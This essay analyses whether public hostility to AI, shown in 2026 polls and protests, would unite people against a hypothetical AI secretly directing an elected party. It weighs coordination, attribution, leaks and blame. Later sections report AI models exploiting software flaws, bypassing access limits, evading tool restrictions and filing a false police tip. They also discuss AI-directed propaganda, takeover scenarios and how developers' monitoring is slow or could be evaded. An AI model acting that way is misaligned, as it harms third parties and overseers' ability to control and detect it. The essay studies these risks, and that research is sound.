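In a newspaper commentary on their robot studies, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared robot workers to the aliens in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack makes the people of Earth put aside their differences. The people in the film risk their lives for one another, which takes much more commitment than moving a slider on a questionnaire.

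The threshold formula shows how much closeness could achieve. Suppose that the employers value each unit the unions gain at *w* units of their own, and that *s* and *f* are the same for both groups. Whether the employers join makes a difference to the unions only if the unions are resisting, and then it raises the unions' payoff from *f* to *s*. The employers should therefore resist if

*p* > (*a* − *f*) / [(*s* − *f*)(1 + *w*)].

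With *s* = 8 and *f* = 1 as before, the threshold for employers at *a* = 6 falls from 71 to 65 percent if *w* is 0.1. Employers at *a* = 9 would never resist for their own sake, but they might if *w* is above one seventh. At *w* = 0.25, they would still need to be 91 percent sure that the unions would resist too. The unions would also have to know how the employers felt, or they would still expect to fight alone.

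Closeness could therefore break a government's hold on a group it has bought off. But the employers would have to give up something of their own for people they had regarded as outsiders, and no one in the six robot studies was asked to do that.

Those studies also didn't measure feelings towards supporters of a rival party, which may be harder to change. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 608 American partisans how many minutes they would spend contemplating their own death to avoid talking to the other side. They would accept 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 to avoid an AI chatbot that spoke for the opposing party. A chat with a bot is less awkward than one with a stranger, so this doesn't prove that they felt closer to machines than to their opponents. It does show that they were no more willing to talk to an opponent who was human.

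People can also see a machine as part of their own group. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on human–robot interaction, describes an experiment in which participants gave "painful" blasts of noise to humans on the other team to spare robots on their own. If the reform party's supporters think of the AI as theirs, the leak may not change who they see as "us" and "them".

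Unlike a robot workforce, the party's AI is not a visible rival. Before the leak, people hurt by its policies would blame some group of humans, as workers who lose out from automation often do. After the leak they could blame the AI, but they would first have to picture it as a rival. Participants given the robot prompt in Study 6 read that robots might soon be "even running for office", and a robot candidate would be easy to picture. But the reform party's AI was never on a ballot or a poster, and the ministers would describe it as office software, which makes it sound much more like a tool than a rival.

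## How strong is hostility to AI, and has it produced joint action?

Many people in the United States already see AI as a danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 73 percent were worried that AI might one day threaten humanity's survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

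The 38 percent who are very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people might act than the 73 percent, which includes people who are only somewhat concerned. The question is about future systems that "could potentially" be a threat, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely and have no plans to do anything about.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly in the United States, by 64 percent to the 8 percent who think it is developing too slowly. These figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence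 is developing too fast*).

Fewer people want to stop AI altogether than to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development.

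Question wording can change such results considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. More people were negative than positive in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. In an Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good". Only about one American in five therefore has strong feelings about AI, and those feelings are mostly negative.

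Disliking AI doesn't stop people from relying on it. In the AP-NORC survey, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the midterm elections, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. An AI trying to influence elections would already have people asking for its advice.

### Is the rest of the world as worried?

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

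Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Across all 32 countries, about as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and many say both. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to relieve nervousness, since people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of the future. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

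So it matters which country the reform party is in. In much of Asia or Latin America, the public would already have a fairly favorable view of AI when it learned that an AI had chosen the government's strategy. But these surveys were about products, daily life and the economy, and people who like using a translation app may still object to an AI choosing their ministers.

### What are people hostile to?

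The hope that exposing the AI would unite people against it depends on their seeing the AI itself as the opponent. When Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents had to pick one, so many of the 52 percent may fear autonomous AI as well, but humans were still the more common choice.

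AI companies are an obvious target of the hostility. In the same poll, 45 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, 29 percent did not trust them much, and 3 percent trusted them a lot. Worry about jobs is another large part of the hostility. McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern has kept climbing and that they worry about AI taking jobs. An earlier CBS News poll, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, found that most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

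One person can hold several of these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks that run around the clock. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he had no way to control where AI was going. He sounds like what Park and Tegmark call a defeatist, and a poll would count him among those concerned about AI.

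Protesters have mostly chosen more immediate targets than AI itself. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an article by two activists, describes more than 40 protests in August 2026, with over a thousand participants, against data centres, surveillance technology and politicians who take money from technology companies. Police arrested young people at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, and more than 300 people rallied outside the New York office of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with the immigration authorities. The activists write that they "are not afraid of AI or technology" and object only to the version these corporations are selling.

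The activists' best example of joint action comes from Ypsilanti, Michigan, where residents from across the political spectrum opposed a data centre for nuclear weapons research. On 18 August, the township's board voted unanimously to halt the expansion of large electrical infrastructure for six months. The water board said it would not supply data centres for up to a year. The University of Michigan, one of the two institutions behind the project, has nevertheless confirmed that it will build. This account comes from the activists, who have good reason to make the movement look broad, but the votes are real and did put obstacles in the project's way.

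A data centre is a much easier target than a political strategy. It has an address, a planning application that the local council must approve or reject, and neighbours who all hear the same hum. Like the single house on Schelling's map, it gives people an obvious place to meet. The reform party's AI offers no such place unless someone finds out where it runs. The AI imagined in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* depends on one large data centre, so it would at least have an address.

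If people mostly fear companies and human misuse, the leak could still make them furious, but they would probably look for humans to blame, such as the ministers, the consultancy or the firm that built the model. That could bring down the government, but it would be an ordinary scandal in which some people defend the accused, not humanity uniting against an outsider.

### Does the concern cross party lines?

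American Democrats and Republicans largely agree on the broadest questions about AI. Majorities of both think it is developing too fast, and similar shares of each want the government to give high priority to human control of AI, the protection of workers and innovation. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better. Among all adults, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job, which suggests that the issue is still partly open. The research organisation Clearer Thinking studied sixteen worries about AI and found that people's political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern.

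The trend is less encouraging, because the gap between liberals and conservatives has widened. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent.

YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 percent in a random sample. But a panel's faults should matter less when YouGov compares its own results over time, and Pew's random samples also show Democrats becoming more worried. The share of Democrats who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025, according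 to Pew Research Center (2025), and Roser gives 56 percent for June 2026.

The party gap also varies a lot with the question and the date. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the danger that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Later it asked about the speed of AI's progress, in a poll around the end of May (YouGov, 2026), and about the seriousness of AI's risks (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

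| Source and date (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early in the year | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Pew, in Roser, 22–28 June | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
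| AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The table indicates that the parties already differed before September, when AI risk dominated the news. The gaps are between 5 and 9 points up to June and above 20 in September. This increase doesn't establish that the parties moved further apart over the summer, because the questions differ, and the only two that nearly match, on the speed of development, come from different pollsters.

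The split may have a political cause. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans are more eager than Democrats to compete with other countries over AI. Pew also found that Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, a period in which their party won back the White House. Perhaps many of them became calmer about AI once their own side was in charge of it. This is only a guess, since other things happened in those two years too. If it is right, it is a problem for the optimists, because after a leak the reform party's leaders would be telling their voters that the AI was on their side.

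But the gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. In 2026, more Americans were worried about extinction than in 2023, including more than four in ten conservatives. That is enough people for a joint campaign, provided the conservatives among them don't come to see the cause as liberal.

### Sanders, Bannon and a suspicion of hidden backers

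Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 14 September that he would speak the next day at a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Bernie Sanders, the best-known senator of the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House and a leading voice of the populist right.

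The programme also included a Republican senator, the chair of the Democrats' progressive caucus in Congress, union leaders, actors, a Catholic archbishop and an official of the National Association of Evangelicals. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Max Tegmark co-founded, organised the event. It looked like an attempt to build the united "pro-human movement" that Park and Tegmark, based on their model, recommend when the opponent is strong.

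Conservatives can learn from a poll that 76 percent of Democrats think AI is moving too fast. If they see Bannon on the same bill as Sanders, they also learn that a prominent person on each side is willing to be seen with the other, and that Democrats can see this too, neither of which a poll can show. In the two-group model, this raises each side's estimate *p* of the chance that the other will join.

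Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn also publicly supported a push for human-controlled AI while a president from their own side was arguing against a slowdown. This supports the optimists' view, because the reform party's supporters would also have to go against their own leaders.

But a politician risks little by speaking at an assembly. Employers who joined the unions against the reform party would risk losing a tax cut and perhaps their safety. The speakers also wanted different things. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, cited an agreement with Microsoft on pupils' data as the kind of solution she wanted. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from AI and social media. Bannon attacked "the Oligarchs". All of them could support the institute's declaration because it leaves open who would have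 to give up what. It asks that companies answer for the harm they do, that no small group gains too much power and that people keep control of their own choices. Curi judged it "far from settled" whether such alliances would lead to public policy.

Such an alliance is also easy to smear. In July 2026, eight weeks before the assembly, the conservative website Townhall published Curtis (2026), *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Curtis told readers that people on the left were secretly behind a campaign that conservatives might have thought was their own.

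The accusation could do damage even if it were false, just by making conservatives wonder whether the other conservatives at a meeting are real. Someone who might have joined neighbours in opposing a data centre would then have a reason to stay away and to expect others to do the same. In the model, *p* would fall even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

Being open about who takes part gives the movement some defence against exposure. Nobody can expose the left-wing participants in the Pro-Human Assembly, because the programme listed Sanders next to Bannon. Conservative critics of AI can also name well-known conservatives who agree with them. That answers the suspicion that the movement has no real conservatives, but it doesn't show who pays for a particular local campaign.

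An accusation like Curtis's would help the reform party in two ways. Its ministers could say that their political opponents had organised the protests against the AI, and some voters would believe them. Voters who have often heard that somebody is secretly running a movement may also treat the leak about the AI as the same old charge, even though the news is extraordinary. This weakens the optimists' argument that an AI in charge would stand out from the usual political complaints.

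### What followed Coxon's resignation?

Coxon's departure is the closest thing so far to a public alarm about AI from an insider. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

Attention is the safest effect to credit to him, at least in part. He gave interviews and was one of the main attractions at the assembly. But people had other reasons to pay attention that month. Curi mentions alarming cybersecurity breaches involving AI. Some of the most powerful people in the industry endorsed slower development the weekend before the assembly. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by citing "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and the race between the United States and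 China.

The surge did not change every opinion. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good. In September the figures were 53 and 34 percent. In May, YouGov found that 71 percent already thought AI was moving too fast, months before anyone outside the industry was likely to have heard of Coxon. Opinion on the more extreme risks may have moved more, since YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the title of its September report.

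The August protests came before the resignation, so it didn't cause them. They were about data centres, jobs, schools and corporate money, and people in Ypsilanti had been objecting to their data centre for two years. If later protests attracted more people, part of the increase would be due to a movement that already had local groups and a list of targets.

The most concrete development after Coxon quit was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump a few weeks later, on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

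By early December, none of the deadlines the accord set for six companies had arrived. Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to overlook a misaligned system. But the accord is voluntary, and it covers how companies behave, not what voters, courts or unions should do about an elected government that takes its orders from an AI. Coxon may have helped bring the accord about by raising the political pressure. The breaches, the rivalry with China and the companies' own support for a slowdown may also have contributed, and the order of events isn't enough to separate these causes.

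Several speakers at the assembly hoped to make AI an issue in the November midterms, which the Democrats won. Investors thought the result might matter for AI, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) listed a possible slowdown in data centre construction among their worries. The result doesn't show that AI decided many votes, because a president's party usually loses ground in the midterms. Although 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue six weeks before the election, compared with 21 percent who trusted the Republicans more.

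AI's critics did badly in an earlier electoral test in June 2026, when Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, lost a congressional primary that had centred on AI safety. A single primary has too many local causes to be good evidence about the country, but this one does show that a politician can campaign mainly on AI safety and lose, even though most Americans are worried about AI.

Coxon's warning as a whistleblower also differs from the revelation in the reform party's case. He warned about what AI might do in future, and he accused companies that few people trusted. The leaked records would be more alarming because they would be about something an AI had already done. But the politicians who had helped it would be much more popular than those companies, since a majority had chosen them.

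### From disliking AI to resisting a popular government

Suppose that half the voters support the reform party and that the country is as worried about AI as the United States. If 73 percent of voters are concerned that AI threatens human survival, at least 23 percent of voters both support the party and share that concern. That is at least 46 percent of the party's supporters, so the party cannot dismiss worry about AI as something that only its opponents feel.

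The overlap is less certain among people who feel strongly. Only 38 percent of Americans are very concerned about AI, and all of them could be in the half that opposes the party. If concern had nothing to do with party, 19 of every 100 voters would be very concerned supporters. The party would drop from 50 to 31 percent if all of them left, and to about 40 percent if half did. In either case, it could lose a fair election. But fewer would leave if the party's supporters are as relaxed about AI as American Republicans seem to be, or if they become relaxed once their leaders defend the AI.

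This calculation assumes that people apply a general worry to particular cases, and they often don't. The magazine The Argument found that American voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, even though many of them dislike AI. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. People seem more willing to support drastic measures where AI has already arrived. In the reform party's country, AI has arrived in government, but its effect on many voters so far has been a cheaper flat.

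General hostility should still help with coordination. Polls are public, so the unions can read that most people are uneasy about AI, and they know that the employers can read it too. If the leak came out in such a country, each group would know that it was not alone in being disturbed. But it would not know whether the other was disturbed enough to strike or to give up a tax cut, which none of these polls measured. Widespread distrust of companies and parties makes joint action harder still, because it leaves few people whom both groups would follow.

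Polls taken before a crisis may also underestimate the reaction to it. In a discussion published by The Argument, its director of political data compared AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the court did it. People who tell pollsters they are somewhat concerned about AI might likewise be far angrier if they learned that one had been governing them.

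The comparison is a fair reason not to treat the polls as a ceiling on hostility. It gives less support to the idea that everyone would unite, because the anger over *Roe* helped one party against the other. After a leak, there could be a backlash on that scale, and the reform party could still have a large, loyal minority behind it and keep the electoral commission and the public broadcaster.

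## Would people find out, believe it and blame the AI?

When the Supreme Court ended *Roe*, everyone could see that the ruling was real and that the court had made it, so angry voters knew whom to blame. The reform party's voters might have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved until a leak, and even then they would not know whether the leak was true or whom to blame.

### Finding out

The best-known kind of covert influence online uses fake people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could add to this through malicious *AI swarms*, which it defines as sets of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these agents.

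Earlier operations had to rely on people or crude scripts, which limited them. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Platforms usually catch such campaigns by spotting accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. A swarm's accounts could differ as much as real people do, so this method would work less well. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is a projection, and they think growing public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets could limit the damage.

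A swarm involves a lie that someone can prove, because its members don't exist and a reporter who asks to meet one won't be able to.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of campaign without that weakness, called *cyborg propaganda*. An organiser issues an instruction, such as "oppose this tax bill". An AI then writes a different message for each volunteer, in a style that suits them, and the volunteers approve the messages and post them under their own names.

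A reporter who traces one of these posts will find a real voter who truthfully says that she agrees with it. She may even be grateful for help putting her opinion into words. The campaign deceives people by making it look as if thousands of people had the same thought independently, and a reporter can't detect that from any single account. To expose the campaign, someone has to find the organiser's instructions and show where they came from. Even then, the instructions may lead back to a human who did little. Kunst and colleagues describe an "autopilot" mode in which the AI picks divisive issues and drafts the instructions, so that the organiser, like the volunteers, mostly approves what the AI has written.

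Parts of this system are already on sale. One platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for supporters to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues don't claim that an AI chose the aims of any of these campaigns, and they consider it unsettled how much influence operations persuade people. But the reform party is built in much the same way, with ministers instead of supporters. The ministers are all real people with real careers, so a journalist who checks their backgrounds will find nothing wrong.

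Companies sell these tools openly and recruit users through app stores, so Kunst and colleagues think investigators can follow a money trail that secret networks of fake accounts don't leave. They propose making the companies register, as American political action committees do. Registration would help show who pays for a campaign, but it would be less useful for showing who runs it, because an AI that worked through a consultancy would be registered under the consultancy's name.

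### Believing it

Once the records become public, someone has to show that they are genuine, that the AI rather than the party's staff made the decisions, and that it was pursuing a goal nobody had given it. A minister can admit that the records are genuine and still deny the other two claims.

Attribution also has to convince many of the government's own supporters, and not just the people who already opposed it.

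As AI gets better at faking documents and recordings, real ones become easier to dismiss as fakes. Researchers call this benefit to the guilty the *liar's dividend*. The ministers would only need their supporters to think the records might be forged, which is much easier than proving that they were.

They could attack whoever exposes them in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, and that swarms could harass whistleblowers and journalists until they withdraw from public life. Some operators might welcome exposure, because news that much of what people read is fake can cause as much confusion as the fakes did.

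The party's opponents could also weaken the charge by making it too often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one governing party in twenty takes its orders from an AI, and that opponents of such a party say so 90 percent of the time. If they say the same of 10 percent of innocent parties, a voter who hears the charge should think it 32 percent likely to be true. If they say it of half the innocent parties, the figure falls to 9 percent. Opposition parties are tempted to make false charges because accusations are easy to make, and each party gains from its own accusations while all of them share the loss of credibility.

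Leaked records are much better evidence than an accusation, but the same arithmetic applies to them once anyone can forge convincing ones. A check by people whom both sides trust would help most. One precedent is the independent review of leaked files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" builds psychological profiles of political targets and produces content at scale. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab reviewed the files, which is partly why Kunst and colleagues rely on them. However, those researchers didn't have to convince millions of voters that an AI was behind a movement they supported.

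Schroeder and colleagues propose a permanent "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence. They also suggest an impartial body that could investigate claims in serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports. The reform party's supporters would need a reason to trust such a body before the leak. If they first heard of it when it accused their government, they would probably assume it was part of the opposition.

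### When does assistance become direction?

Even voters who accept the records may not find them unusual. Kunst and colleagues report that LogiVote's sellers approach campaigners across the political spectrum, and expect an arms race in which any party that refuses such tools falls behind. Once every campaign routinely uses AI, the charge against the reform party depends on where people draw the line between assisting a campaign and directing it.

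Existing law does little to help draw the line. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text as an editor. The reform party did nothing wrong by that standard, since a human signed everything.

Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for a tool of this kind to empower its users. Poor groups must be able to get it on the same terms as rich ones. Users must be able to see who is behind the instructions and what they are for, and to change the messages substantially. The operator must also be identifiable and accountable. In their view, the commercial tools fail all four. These conditions are about volunteers, but most of them suggest questions that a court or an inquiry could ask about a party's leaders:

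| Question | Suggests assistance | Suggests direction |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | People had settled on it before the AI made a plan | The AI proposed it, or the leaders can't say what it is |
| What happened when they disagreed? | People overruled the AI on something important, and that was the end of it | People gave way, or lost their posts |
| Could they check its reasons? | The leaders or an outside auditor could examine its work | They saw only its recommendations |
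| Could they replace it? | Staff or another system could take over | The organisation would stop working |
| Who chose its supervisors? | Party members or voters | The AI |

According to the records, the reform party's AI selected the party's leaders. This is probably the most damaging finding, because a human veto is a weak check on the AI if the AI chose the people who hold it.

The other answers need more care. A minister who follows the AI's advice 99 times out of 100 may simply be getting good advice, so an inquiry can learn more from the hundredth case than from the other 99. Even that case may be misleading, because a capable AI could lose arguments about small things and still keep its influence. The disagreements that matter most are about the AI's own position, such as its budget, its access to information or a plan to replace it. Dependence can also be misleading, because a ministry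 may be unable to function without software that has no control over its decisions, such as its payroll system.

An inquiry would therefore need several answers that agree, and it could get them only if the party had kept records of what the AI advised and what people decided. A law could require every party to keep such records. An honest party could then clear itself of a false charge, which would make true charges easier to believe.

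### Who gets the blame?

Two recent disclosures show where anger goes when people learn that an AI has been posing as a person.

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told its members that AI accounts had been taking part in their debates. The Reddit forum invites people to post an opinion and hear arguments against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) notes that a University of Zurich team had run the accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to see whether AI could change people's minds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts made more than a thousand comments, and their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

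Neither Reddit nor the moderators knew about the experiment beforehand. Reddit's spam filters hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to 404 Media, but this evidently did not lead Reddit to the people who ran the accounts. The moderators' announcement included a description of the experiment that the researchers had supplied, which Retraction Watch quoted in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

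People directed their anger at the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts, and its legal chief called what the team did "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators said they did not object to research in general and that OpenAI had done an acceptable experiment with an offline archive of the forum. So their complaint was more about secrecy and consent than about AI persuasion. But at least one member was also bothered by the AI itself. He said he felt violated because he had thought of the forum as a safe place for humans to exchange ideas.

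Blaming the humans in this case was easy and correct, because the researchers had chosen the aim and reviewed the comments before posting them.

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 are a better test, because nobody had asked the AI to do what it did. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Anthropic's Claude models. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

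On 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police through an online form. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and had come to a site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

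*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

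Some of the press treated the AI as the culprit. KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* called the tip the latest case of "rogue behavior" by the technology. The police also objected to an AI presenting invented information as if it came from a witness, but they directed their demands at the company. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must stop their systems from doing this. The White House likewise directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

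The police had little choice, since a company can change its safeguards or pay damages and a model cannot. The response also fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. A false tip in a spam folder is minor, and people might react differently to an AI that had chosen their government. Still, this case led to demands on humans even though no human wanted the result, so most of the anger would probably fall on the reform party's ministers or the AI's developer.

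The optimists could still be right if people blame the developer instead of the AI, because that may force the developer to shut the AI down. Uniting people against the ministers would probably be harder, since they have millions of voters who may defend them, whereas few people felt any loyalty to the Zurich researchers. Anger at the developer would be easier to share, but it might leave the ministers in office.

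### Whose power grab is it?

It is harder to decide whom to blame when a human leader and an AI rise to power together. Suppose the prime minister was ambitious long before the AI came along, and knew about the AI from the start. The AI won the elections for the prime minister, who gave it access to the ministries, and each new power made both of them stronger.

Some observers will think a would-be dictator is using the AI as an effective tool, while others will think the AI is using that person as a convincing front. The leaked records could support either view, because as long as the two want the same things, every decision looks the same whoever made it. Only a serious disagreement between them would show who was in charge, and both have good reason to avoid one.

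Kunst and colleagues point out that people can already use a service called RentAHuman.ai to rent themselves out for tasks that an AI directs and pays for. In this simple case, the human provides an identity for carrying out the AI's intentions and wants only the money. The prime minister's case is more complicated because the prime minister wants power, so there are two sets of intentions to separate.

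People's demands will depend on whom they blame. People who see a human power grab will want to remove the prime minister, but may be happy to let the next government keep such a useful system. People who see an AI takeover will want to switch the system off, and may think the prime minister is the right person to do it. The prime minister could encourage this second view by claiming to be a victim and promising a review. If the unions march for a resignation while the employers petition for a shutdown, a concession to one group might separate it from the other.

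They could avoid this by agreeing on measures that make sense whichever of them is right. They could cut the AI off from government and have an independent body run a new election, which would deal with both dangers without anyone first having to prove who was using whom. But each group would have to accept a measure it thought partly unnecessary, and the prime minister's supporters would have to give up an election victory because of what other people believed about an AI.

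### Could it stay secret for long?

Optimists can reply that a conspiracy of this size wouldn't stay secret, because somebody would talk, a journalist would trace the money, or the AI's developer would notice something in its records.

The strength of this reply depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each of them has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people keep it for *t* years is 0.98^(*nt*). Over the eighteen months that the reform party had, that chance is 74 percent for ten people and 5 percent for a hundred. The 2 percent is a guess, and people who share a secret also watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But the calculation shows why unwitting proxies matter so much, since with them a party can have thousands of members and still have only ten people who could reveal the secret.

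History is a poor guide to how often secrets come out, because we only know about the ones that did. Even those can take years to emerge. GoLaxy's files document a 2020 campaign against Hong Kong's protest movement, and a review of the files appeared in 2025.

Monitoring by the developer is more promising, because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. AI companies can keep transcripts of what their models do and search them afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how extensive such a search can be. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had broken into real outside systems. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The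 search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

The same episode shows how slow discovery can be. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set containing an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Another incident, from April, went undetected for roughly three months. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the first three companies affected had not noticed.

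Anthropic had full transcripts, and the models had little reason to hide what they were doing because they believed they were in an exercise. A misaligned AI with a political plan would have strong reason to hide its actions. Using Claude to check Claude is also less reassuring if both copies might share the fault. A developer can search only the records it holds, which would not include those of a model running on someone else's computers.

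The optimists are probably right that an AI could not keep a large secret indefinitely, at least if it ran on the servers of a company that was looking. But a delay of several months seems normal even when nobody is hiding anything, and the reform party needed only eighteen months to replace the heads of the electoral commission and the public broadcaster. Better monitoring could shorten that delay. It would also produce the best evidence of who made the decisions, since a complete log shows what the AI proposed and what people changed. However, the log would belong to an AI company, and if the company might be liable for the AI's conduct, it would have reason to claim that the AI was a tool the ministers had misused.

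## Would supporters leave a cause once they learned an AI was behind it?

If the reform party's supporters accept that the records are genuine and that an AI ran their party, they may dislike this and still like the party. The closest situation researchers have tested is news that a foreign power helped one's own side in an election. In both cases, an outsider with no right to vote has tried to influence the result, and one party has gained.

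### Foreign help for one's own side

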